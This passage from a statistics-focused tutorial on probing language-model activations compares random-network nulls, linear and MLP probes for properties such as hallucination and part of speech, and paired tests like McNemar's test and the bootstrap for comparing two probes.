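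*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in small sets of activation coordinates. It compares three trained models with random versions of them. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 trained and 0.61 random, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random networks' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. The differences are large, but the paper used only one random network per model (*B* = 1). The smallest possible p-value is then 0.5, so a significance test requires more random networks.

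Twenty draws are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. The researcher doesn't have to train the network for each draw, but does have to run all the statements through it again. Shuffling the labels avoids this because it reuses the saved activations.

The paper also recommends nulls that take less compute or are more targeted. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer matters, and probing a partly trained checkpoint shows whether the property was decodable earlier in training. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but these are no use for ridge regression or L2-penalised logistic regression, because rotation doesn't affect their predictions. Every null score would equal the observed one, so the p-value would be 1 however much the network had learned.

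### Three experiments with random networks

The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the p-value formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. If the trained network is effectively another random draw, its probe score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores, which are its own and those of 100 random networks. All three experiments use 10-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used once as the test set.

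The first probes BERT for the sentiment of film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens in each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on the averages. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained network, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies, though the difference grew in later layers.

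This result is surprising for a model as capable as BERT, but BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A few positive or negative words are enough to identify the tone of many reviews, so even a random network provides useful averages. The test may also have had too little power to detect a modest benefit from training.

The second experiment uses logistic regression to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences, again comparing BERT with 100 fully random copies. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random copies. Even they beat the random copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag, probably because a probe can memorise each word's usual tag, as with Hewitt and Liang's untrained network.

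The third uses a ridge regression probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, averaged over the tokens of each place's name. Here the 100 random versions of the network kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, so a good deal of geographic information is available before any layer processes the name. Passing them through all the random layers lowered *R*² to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the trained network's *R*² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random versions.

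Those standard deviations measure the spread among random networks. If the 100 random networks give almost identical scores, a modest improvement in *R*² can be 25 standard deviations, so a reader needs the difference in *R*² as well.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what is in its embeddings. The comparison with random layers cannot establish this by itself, because random layers damage the information that passes through them. Suppose a trained network had an *R*² of 0.43 in its last layer. That would exceed the random networks' 0.38, but a linear probe would still recover less geography from that layer than from the embeddings, where *R*² is 0.45. To show that the trained layers add something, the researcher also has to compare them with the embeddings.

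### The objection that random networks carry information too

A random network's activations still contain the text, so the network does not lack the property. Someone who shares the view of Pimentel and colleagues could therefore object that the null is far too strict. If a probe can find parts of speech in a random network, the information is there, and finding it in an untrained network does not make it any less present in the trained one.

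*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the premise and warns against reading its second experiment as evidence that the outer layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the tokens and survives random layers. But it argues that comparison with guessing mixes up structure that the network computed with structure already present in the input. The quantity of interest is the trained network's score minus the random networks' score.

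That answer helps a researcher who wants to know what training contributed. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a later layer could use, because that depends on the total information available, regardless of its origin. A network may use information heavily even when the increment is small, since the input may already supply it in a convenient form that training doesn't need to improve.

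The size of the problem depends on the property. The paper suggests that a property a linear probe cannot recover from the tokens would make a useful contrast. The truth of the city statements looks like such a property, since Garg's text classifiers could not predict it. A probe of a random network should also do badly on it, so nearly all of a probe's score above 0.5 on the trained network would count as increment. For the number comparisons, which those classifiers could predict easily, the increment could be close to zero.

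The increment also matters when comparing linear and nonlinear probes, because each kind of probe has its own null score. In the running example, the linear probe scores 0.90 and the MLP 0.99. Suppose that on random networks they average 0.55 and 0.64. Both increments are then 0.35, and the gap of 0.09 could come from what an MLP can compute from the input tokens rather than from nonlinear structure that the network learned. If both probes scored 0.50 on random networks, the input tokens would not explain the gap. A researcher who runs only the linear probe on random networks cannot distinguish these cases. Even with both null scores, subtracting accuracies is crude near the ceiling, where an MLP at 0.99 has almost no room to improve, and a gap between two probes needs its own test.

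### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can outperform every null in the table by detecting a property that the network does not use. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training encoders only on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to decide whether one sentence followed from the other. A probe on one of these encoders still identified tense 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of encoder trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses.

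Pretrained word vectors explain much of the accuracy, but not all of it. With randomly initialized word vectors, the accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In another experiment, the network's task was to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, where it carried no information about the answer. A probe still detected whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, although accuracy was lower when the network was small. The researchers suggest that networks with spare capacity encode such properties incidentally.

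None of the nulls above would show that tense was useless for the encoder's task. The activations are related to tense, and training the word vectors made tense easier to decode, so the probe would do better than it does with shuffled labels or random embeddings.

Language models might be different, since nearly any property of a text could help to predict words. To test whether BERT uses a property this way, Elazar and colleagues removed it from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe was only about as accurate as always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

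| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probes for parts of speech and for phrase starts had similar accuracies, but removing part-of-speech information greatly reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words, while removing phrase-start information did not. As a control, removing 585 random directions already lowered BERT's accuracy by 38 points, so only the further drop from 56.5 to 12.3 is evidence about parts of speech in particular.

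Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed the network's performance (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.9 to be significant, so this result does not rule out a relationship. The contrast between individual properties is better evidence that a network does not necessarily use a property that a probe predicts accurately.

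The result for phrase starts also doesn't show that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the output, and they suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Their method removes only what linear probes can find, so a nonlinear encoding of phrase boundaries could have survived.

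## What comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes have found in language models

To judge whether a network encodes a property nonlinearly, researchers usually measure the linear separability gap, which is a nonlinear probe's held-out score minus a linear probe's score on the same activations. They take a gap near zero to mean that the encoding is linear and a positive gap to mean that it is partly nonlinear. In the running example, the linear probe's accuracy is 0.90 and the nonlinear probe's is 0.99, so on this reading the gap of 0.09 would mean that the network stores some of its information about truth nonlinearly.

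This interpretation assumes that each score is close to the best its probe family can reach with the available data, which was not true in several recent comparisons. In those, whether the linear or the nonlinear probe scored higher depended on the penalty applied to the linear probe, on whether the probes were scored by accuracy or selectivity, and on the layer.

### Inflections and lemmas in 25 models

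Li and Subramani trained ridge regression and MLP probes on 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. The two tasks were to identify a word's lemma and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. On inflection, both probes were right more than 90% of the time in most layers of the models tested on English, and their scores rarely differed by more than two percentage points. These results fit the usual reading well, since a nonlinear probe can add little when a linear one is already right 97% of the time.

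An earlier version of the paper also included random forests, which the current version omits. The forests scored only 0.65 to 0.90 on inflection. These lower scores add little support for a linear encoding, because forests do badly whenever a network spreads a property over many coordinates.

Li and Subramani conclude that lemma information becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, but their English accuracies only partly support this. The MLP was more accurate than ridge regression in 6 of 20 models at the input end of the network, 18 halfway through, 18 three quarters of the way through, and 7 at the last layer. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, ridge regression had an accuracy of 0.530 and the MLP 0.075.

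Ridge regression decoded the lemma information in the last layers, so the MLP must have failed to learn the task. One likely reason is its narrow hidden layer of 64 units. We therefore can't use the last layers to judge whether lemma information has become more or less linear.

The sign of the gap also depends on the score. The current version of the paper defines the gap as a difference in selectivity, while an earlier version used accuracy. The two definitions disagree about lemmas. These are the figures for the middle layer of BERT-Base, with control accuracy calculated as accuracy minus selectivity:

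| Task and score | Ridge regression | MLP | MLP minus ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma, accuracy | 0.665 | 0.808 | +0.143 |
| Lemma, control accuracy | 0.531 | 0.739 | +0.208 |
| Lemma, selectivity | 0.134 | 0.069 | −0.065 |
| Inflection, accuracy | 0.977 | 0.983 | +0.006 |
| Inflection, control accuracy | 0.421 | 0.567 | +0.146 |
| Inflection, selectivity | 0.556 | 0.416 | −0.140 |

For lemmas, the MLP probe halfway through the network was more accurate in 18 of the 20 models but less selective in all 20. Li and Subramani interpret lower selectivity as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity picks up spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure.

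For inflection, both probes do almost equally well on the real labels, so the negative gap comes almost entirely from the control task, as it did in Hewitt and Liang's tagging results.

Selectivity is a poor measure for lemma probes because the control task is so similar to the real one. A word's form nearly always determines its lemma, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and mapping it to a memorised lemma. The control task requires the same two steps, with random labels instead of lemmas. Subtracting accuracy on the control task therefore removes much of what the researcher wanted to measure.

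This is clearest in Chinese, where words seldom change form, so almost every word is its own lemma and the real labels are about as arbitrary as the random ones. Ridge regression's selectivity was within about 0.003 of zero in all the Chinese models, although its accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. Pimentel and colleagues, who regard memorising vocabulary as part of knowing a language, would have no reason to discount those accuracies. If a paper reports the gaps in accuracy and control accuracy separately, readers can decide for themselves whether to discount them.

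### Six probes on the same activations

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared many probes for hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported. The study used three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The datasets supplied both the factual and the hallucinated answers, and the models only read them. Each AUROC below is an average over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

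| Probe | Boundary | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Linear | 0.834 |
| LDA with a shrunken covariance matrix | Linear | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | Linear | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong L2 penalty | Linear | 0.952 |
| MLP, a published design called SAPLMA | Nonlinear | 0.919 |
| MLP, 256 hidden units with dropout | Nonlinear | 0.952 |

The four linear probes differ from one another by up to 0.118, so the gap between linear and nonlinear probes could be almost anything in that range, depending on which two a researcher trains. The gap is +0.024 between logistic regression without a penalty and the 256-unit MLP, and −0.033 between penalised logistic regression and SAPLMA. The gap between the best probe of each kind is 0.000, and those two differed by no more than 0.002 in any of the nine combinations.

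The figure for unpenalised logistic regression is uncertain because the paper gives its average over the nine combinations as 0.928 in the main analysis and 0.950 in an appendix. If 0.950 is right, the penalty made almost no difference on these models, although it made a clear difference in a separate experiment described below.

Most of the gain over the difference of means comes from accounting for how the coordinates vary together. With about 4,000 coordinates, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate, and shrinkage helps by pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix. LDA with shrinkage recovers 73% of the gap between the difference of means (0.834) and the MLP (0.952). Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal appears complex mostly because of this estimation problem, not because of nonlinear structure. If they had compared only the difference of means with the MLP, they would have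 found a gap of 0.118 and missed that a better linear probe closes it.

They also argue that a single shift dominates the signal, because the AUROC fell to 0.499 when they removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations. Apart from sampling error, that fall to chance was guaranteed, whatever other structure the activations contain. Removing the direction makes the average activations of the two classes identical, so logistic regression gives every coordinate a weight of zero, just as it did for the product of two features. The improvement from 0.834 to 0.952 is more informative, and it shows that a good linear probe relies on many other directions too.

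No nonlinear probe can beat the best linear one if the activations in each class have a Gaussian distribution and both classes have the same covariance matrix. The log-odds that an activation belongs to the positive class are then exactly the linear score that LDA computes. If the covariance matrices differ, the log-odds also contain squares and products of coordinates, which an MLP can use.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the two classes vary by similar amounts along their main directions of variation, and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the amounts. This check does not compare the directions themselves, so two classes could pass it and still vary along different axes. The activations also failed tests for a Gaussian distribution in all nine combinations. The best evidence for a linear boundary is therefore that the MLP did not improve on logistic regression.

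### How the penalty can create or hide a gap

The effect of tuning the penalty is easiest to see in Lee and colleagues' experiment on instruction-tuned versions of the models. They trained logistic regression on the same activations, from each model's best layer, with scikit-learn's default penalty (*C* = 1) and a stronger one (*C* = 0.001). *C* is the inverse of the *λ* in the earlier formula.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, *C* = 1 | Logistic regression, *C* = 0.001 | MLP |
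|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| HaluEval | 0.935 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| FaithDial | 0.937 | 0.954 | 0.947 |
| Mean | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.950 |

With the default penalty, the MLP scores higher than logistic regression on all three datasets, by 0.010 to 0.021. With a stronger penalty, logistic regression scores higher on all three, by 0.002 to 0.009. A linear boundary could reach the higher score, but the default penalty was too weak to stop the linear probe from fitting noise in the training data. A researcher who used only the default penalty could easily have reported a small but consistent nonlinear component.

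Preprocessing also affected the MLP, whose mean AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.938 when Lee and colleagues first reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation. Comparing each of the two linear probes with each version of the MLP gives four gaps in mean AUROC, from −0.019 to +0.015.

The average gap of −0.007 between the best two doesn't show that linear probes are better either. Lee and colleagues tried a range of penalties for logistic regression, but the MLP they describe had a fixed width and dropout rate. A similar search might have raised the MLP's score.

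Matched tuning means giving each probe family a fair chance to reach its best score. Giving both the same penalty or learning rate does not achieve this. A researcher can search each family's settings on validation data until the validation score stops improving, then score the chosen probe once on the test data. The MLP needs several random starts at each setting, so it will usually take more fits than the linear probe, which is fair as long as the test data play no part in choosing the probe.

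The best settings also change with the amount of data. Lee and colleagues found that a linear probe restricted to three directions beat logistic regression on the full activations when there were 200 labelled examples or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more. A researcher who copies a regularization penalty from a study with 20,000 examples may therefore get a worse linear probe on a dataset of 1,000 statements.

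### Small gaps on small test sets

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares linear and MLP probes on models whose weights are stored in four bits each to save memory. It tests 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, choosing the best layer for each probe separately. The MLP's AUROC minus the linear probe's ranges from −0.002 to +0.010.

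The consistency is reassuring, but each dataset had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing. An AUROC of 0.914 on 80 balanced statements has a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98. The interval for the difference between two probes on the same statements would be narrower, but a single test set of this size could still be too small to detect an AUROC gap of a few hundredths.

Some of the 12 combinations are also weak tests of factual knowledge. On HaluEval, where the prompt includes a passage of evidence, both probes scored at least 0.997. A single number from the first layer, measuring how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, scored 0.866 to 0.941, so the two kinds of answer must differ in some way that is detectable that early. The zero gap between the probes shows that a linear probe is enough to tell the answers apart, but the probe may be detecting something simpler than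 truth.

The accuracies on Aiersilan's synthetic dataset show a different pattern from the AUROCs. The dataset contains simple paired statements about subjects such as capital cities and chemical symbols.

| Model | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.988 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.992 |

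The MLP's accuracy is 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the linear probe's, although both rank the statements almost perfectly. The linear probe's direction is good, but its threshold for answering "true" is in the wrong place. Short training may be the cause, since 280 training items, batches of 128 and 30 passes through the data give only about 90 weight updates. Moving the threshold, a single number, would close most of the accuracy gap without any nonlinearity.

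In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models for whether an answer to a medical question was correct. They trained the probes on 800 question-and-answer pairs and tested them on 200, the same sizes as in the running example. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Both versions were in the training set or both were in the test set, so a probe could not gain by recognising a question it saw in training. They report that an MLP with 128 hidden units gave no meaningful gain over logistic regression.

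They also found that the difference of means matched logistic regression, whereas Lee and colleagues found it far behind. The amount of data may explain some of this discrepancy. A probe needs many examples to learn how thousands of coordinates vary together, and 800 may be too few for logistic regression to benefit. If so, an MLP would also struggle to learn anything more complicated from them, and the lack of a gap between the MLP and the linear probes would be weak evidence that the encoding is linear.

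### A large gap in favour of the MLP

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest apparent exception. Its probes use a model's activations from before it starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. On mathematics problems at high effort, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and the MLP 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that information about success is still present when the model reasons for longer, but is less linearly separable.

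If this explanation were correct, the gap should grow as effort increases. It was +0.01 at low effort, −0.03 at medium and +0.12 at high, so it was close to zero at low effort and reversed at medium effort. The same paper also trained probes on a different set of mathematics problems to predict how often the model would succeed. The linear probe's rank correlation with the true success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the MLP's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. The linear probe also did better on programming problems at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.64 for the MLP.

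The gap of +0.12 is also the largest in the MLP's favour among the 15 comparisons in the same table. The MLP was ahead in three, level in one and behind in 11, and the median gap was −0.01. The largest of 15 noisy differences will often look impressive even if none of them is real.

The mathematics results are probably noisy. Each is an average over three sets of problems, and one of these, the 2025 AIME, has only 30 problems. If the model failed six of them, an AUROC on that set would have a standard error above 0.1, yet the set counts for a third of the average. The result could still be real, and repeating the experiment with more problems, several random starts and a confidence interval for the difference would help check it.

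The table puts the gap beside others from 2026. All scores are AUROCs.

| Study | Task | Linear | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Hallucinated answers, mean of nine combinations | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Aiersilan | Hallucinated answers, mean of 12 combinations | 0.963 | 0.965 | +0.002 |
| *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* | Exposure to planted instructions | 0.964 | 0.897 | −0.067 |
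| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Success at mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.64 | 0.76 | +0.12 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Success at programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.56 | −0.35 |

The last row almost certainly reflects a failure of training, because the MLP scored 0.56 where the linear probe scored 0.91, even though it could have represented the same pattern. The model solved only 14% of these problems, so the MLP had few examples of success to learn from. Untuned training settings may also explain the MLP's lower score on prompt injection. If unsuitable settings can put an MLP this far below a linear probe, moderately unsuitable ones could reduce a real positive gap to zero.

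### Gaps under distribution shift

A zero gap on one dataset doesn't show that the network has a single linear direction for the property. Lee and colleagues compared the difference-of-means directions from their three datasets and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.12 (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). That is higher than the 0.013 expected for random directions, but the directions are still nearly at right angles. A different flat boundary separates the answers in each dataset.

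Lee and colleagues argue that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question and found a similarity of 0.85. But the two halves were built the same way and share, for example, the style of their right and wrong answers. Probes that detected this style would also give high similarity within a dataset and low similarity between datasets, so the test does not distinguish the two explanations.

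In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues took the difference-of-means direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers that a Qwen model had generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The best probe had reached 0.943 on the supplied answers, but it was a penalised logistic regression, so the gap between the two figures is not the decline of a single probe. A fairer comparison is the 0.815 that the direction alone scored on the supplied answers with a closely related Qwen model. It is unclear from the pilot whether penalised logistic regression or an MLP would have transferred any better.

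The gap between linear and nonlinear probes may also depend on whether the text was supplied to the model or generated by it. In a 2025 study by Liang and Wang, MLPs beat linear probes at detecting hallucinated tokens in text that a model had written freely. Lee and colleagues cite this study and attribute its disagreement with their own results to the difference in setting. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways, so testing the explanation would require training both kinds of probe in both settings.

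Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on textbook-style medical questions, then changed one thing at a time to separate the kinds of change that usually occur together.

| What changed | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style (patient, clinical note or colloquial) | 0.10 |
| Source of questions: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source of questions: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

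Changing the medical specialty had little effect on the probe's performance, while switching to one of the other question collections reduced it twice as much as a change of style. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions and found that format did not explain the loss. They infer that the probe's signal depends on how a dataset is put together as well as on medical knowledge. A zero gap between the linear and MLP probes on the original test set does not reveal this dependence, because both can rely on the same features of the dataset.

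Simpler probes do not necessarily transfer better. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained five kinds of probe on learners' essays, including linear probes and an MLP, and all five failed on essays from a different collection.

A researcher can test whether a gap between the probes is general by measuring it again on new material. Suppose that in the running example the linear probe's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.75 on statements about a new subject. If the MLP's accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.75, its advantage came from features specific to the city statements. If it falls only to 0.88, most of what the MLP learned beyond the linear rule also applies to the new subject, and the case for nonlinear structure in the network is much stronger.

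### What each kind of gap supports

A gap near zero supports the claim that a linear probe recovers about as much as the MLP on this dataset. But a weak MLP could also tie with the linear probe, so the researcher needs to show that the MLP could have found nonlinear structure if there had been any. One way is to test both probes on labels that depend nonlinearly on the activations. The researcher takes the activations from the study, picks two of their main directions of variation, and labels each activation by whether its centred projections onto the two have the same sign. A linear probe should score near 0.5 on these labels. If the MLP also scores near 0.5 with 800 training examples, its tie with the linear probe on truth is very weak evidence against nonlinear structure. If it scores 0.95, the tie is informative, at least about structure of that kind and strength.

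A positive gap shows that the MLP found a better rule than the linear probe did. Before calling the encoding nonlinear, a researcher has to rule out several simpler explanations:

1. A different penalty or a different linear method closes the gap, as with the default penalty in the experiment on instruction-tuned models.
2. The gap appears in accuracy but not in AUROC, which points to a badly placed threshold.
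3. The MLP has an equal advantage on a random network or on control labels, so the gap may come from the input or from memorisation.
4. The gap disappears on new material.
5. Another way of labelling the data makes the property linear, as "mine" and "theirs" did for the Othello board.

Under the fifth explanation, unlike the others, the gap is real for the original labels. It shows that the network encodes a closely related property linearly, and that the researcher's labels are a nonlinear function of that property.

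A negative gap is the least informative result about the encoding, because it usually reflects the difficulty of fitting the MLP. But for someone who needs a working detector and has only that much data, it shows that the linear probe is the better choice.

A more direct test is to build the nonlinear probe on top of the linear one. The researcher fits the best linear probe first, keeps its score *w·h + b*, and trains an MLP to add a correction:

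*new score = w·h + b + v·ReLU(Ah + c)*.

Training starts with *v* = 0, so the new probe initially makes the same predictions as the linear probe. If researchers use validation data to choose when to stop, and allow stopping at the start, they can keep the linear probe whenever the correction doesn't help. The change in held-out score then measures what the nonlinear terms add. This largely prevents the training failures that produce large negative gaps, although the correction may still need more data than the researchers have.

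Repeating the comparison with 200, 400 and 800 training examples shows whether more data would probably change the result. If the two probes score the same at 800 examples, but the MLP's score is still rising quickly while the linear probe's has levelled off, the MLP may score higher with more data. If both have levelled off at the same score, a linear encoding is the better explanation.

Only an intervention can show which form of the information the network uses. Li and Subramani shifted activations from one inflection towards another and found that the predicted inflection nearly always changed, but the predictions came from their own linear probe, so the result doesn't show whether the model's output changed. Lee and colleagues measured the model's own answers to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening the hallucination direction made the answers less truthful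 and removing it made them more truthful, with ten random directions for comparison. This is evidence that the model's answers depend on that direction, but they may also depend on nonlinear features that a linear probe would miss.

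## Testing the difference between two probes on the same examples

Suppose a researcher tests a linear probe and an MLP on the same 1,000 held-out examples. The linear probe gets 860 right (86.0%) and the MLP 874 (87.4%). The MLP may really be better, or it may have been lucky in which examples ended up in the test set. The two accuracies are not enough to tell. The researcher also needs to know how often the probes were right on the same examples:

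| | MLP right | MLP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe right** | 820 | 40 |
| **Linear probe wrong** | 54 | 86 |

The probes were both right or both wrong on 906 examples. The MLP's lead of 14 correct answers comes entirely from the other 94, and a paired test takes this into account.

### McNemar's test

If the two probes were equally accurate on an unlimited supply of similar examples, each of the 94 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the observed split of 54 to 40 with the expected 47 to 47:

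*χ² = (54 − 40)²/(54 + 40) = 196/94 ≈ 2.09*.

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 2.09 gives a p-value of about 0.15. This p-value is two-sided, so it also counts equally large leads for the linear probe, which is sensible because MLPs have often scored below linear probes.

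Software does not always give 0.15 for this table, because the test has several versions. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, applies a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it because counts are whole numbers. The statistic is then 169/94 ≈ 1.80 and the p-value about 0.18. The formula in Stata Blog's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) omits this correction. An exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 40 in 94 coin tosses, which is also about 0.18. A paper should say which version it used, although all three lead to the same conclusion here.

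An unpaired test treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 examples. With a pooled accuracy of 0.867, it computes

*z = 0.014/√(2 × 0.867 × 0.133/1000) ≈ 0.92*,

for a p-value of about 0.36. The formula is wrong for this design because the two accuracies do not vary independently. A test set with many easy examples raises both of them, and that shared luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the table, the correlation between one probe being right and the other being right is 0.59. Taking it into account reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.52 percentage points to 0.97.

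The unpaired test can miss a clear difference. Suppose the linear probe had never been right where the MLP was wrong, so that the four counts were 860, 0, 14 and 126. The accuracies would still be 86.0% and 87.4%, and the unpaired p-value would still be 0.36. But the MLP would be right in all 14 disagreements. If each probe were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, the probability of all 14 going the same way would be about 0.0001.

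The unpaired test can also give too many false positives. Dietterich simulated two learning algorithms with the same overall error rate, where one made more mistakes on one half of the population and the other made more on the other half. If a test set had slightly too many examples from one half, one algorithm looked better, and the difference was often significant under the unpaired test. McNemar's test did not have this problem. With real algorithms and datasets, where the hard examples tend to be the same for both algorithms, the unpaired test had an acceptable rate of false positives but little power to detect real differences. Dietterich sees no justification for ever using the unpaired test.

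### An interval for the difference

The p-value of 0.15 doesn't show how large the MLP's advantage might be. For that, the researcher can calculate the standard error of the paired difference,

*√(94 − 14²/1000)/1000 ≈ 0.0097*,

and go 1.96 standard errors to either side of 1.4 points. The 95% interval is about −0.5 to 3.3 points, so the data are compatible with no difference, with a tiny advantage for the linear probe and with an MLP advantage of 3 points. The unpaired interval would be −1.6 to 4.4.

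The researcher can use the same standard error to estimate how many test examples the comparison needs. If the true difference is 1.4 points and the probes disagree as often as they did here, a paired test needs about 3,800 examples for an 80% chance of a significant result, compared with about 9,200 for an unpaired test.

### Why overlapping intervals prove little

Many papers give each probe its own interval, and readers check whether the two overlap. In the example, the linear probe's 95% interval is 83.8% to 88.2% and the MLP's is 85.3% to 89.5%. These overlap, which agrees with McNemar's test here, but requiring no overlap is far too strict a test for a difference.

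Two intervals are separate only if the gap between the accuracies is larger than the sum of the intervals' half-widths. Here the half-widths are about 2.2 and 2.1 points, and their sum is about 4.2 before rounding. Raschka (2018), in *Algorithm Comparison*, likens the overlap check to a z-test for accuracies from two independent test sets. That z-test requires a gap of only 3.0 points, because independent errors partly cancel, and the paired test requires 1.9. If the probes were equally accurate, their intervals would be separate in fewer than 1 in 50,000 test sets, whereas a 5% test should reject in 1 in 20.

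If the 94 disagreements had split 60 to 34, the linear probe's accuracy would be 85.4% (interval 83.2% to 87.6%) and the MLP's would be 88.0% (86.0% to 90.0%). The intervals would overlap by more than 1.5 percentage points, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.007. A researcher who relied on the overlap would miss a fairly clear difference.

### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test works only for outcomes that are right or wrong. The bootstrap also works for AUROC, cross-entropy, selectivity and almost any other score. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it:

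1. Save both probes' outputs for each of the 1,000 examples.
2. Draw 1,000 examples at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Score both probes on the examples drawn, and subtract the linear probe's score from the MLP's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 10,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the 95% interval.

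On the example table, this gives about the same interval as the formula, −0.5 to 3.3 points. Step 3 keeps the comparison paired by using the same drawn examples for both probes. If the researcher drew separate examples for each probe, the interval would widen to the unpaired one. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which compares ways of training disease classifiers, reuses each draw for all its experimental conditions for this reason.

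A resample with very few examples of one class can give an erratic AUROC. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) avoids this by resampling positive and negative cases separately, so every resample has the original number of each.

One common method for getting a p-value from the bootstrap doubles the share of differences at or below zero (or at or above zero, if that is smaller), which gives about 0.15 in the example. The share of differences larger than the observed 1.4 points can't be used as the p-value, because the bootstrap differences cluster around 1.4, so about half of them are larger than that whether or not the probes really differ.

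### The sign-flip permutation test

This test simulates the null hypothesis directly. If the two probes are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them produced which output on a given example, so the researcher can swap the outputs at random:

1. For each example, subtract the linear probe's score from the MLP's. For accuracy the result is +1, 0 or −1. For cross-entropy it can be any number.
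2. Average the differences over all examples. This is the observed gap.
3. Toss a coin for each example and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads. Average again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and count the averages at least as far from zero as the observed gap.

The formula used for shuffled labels also converts this count to a p-value. For accuracy, flipping the sign of a zero difference has no effect, so only the 94 examples where exactly one probe is correct matter. Flipping the sign of each of these differences with probability 1/2 is the exact version of McNemar's test. The p-value is again about 0.18.

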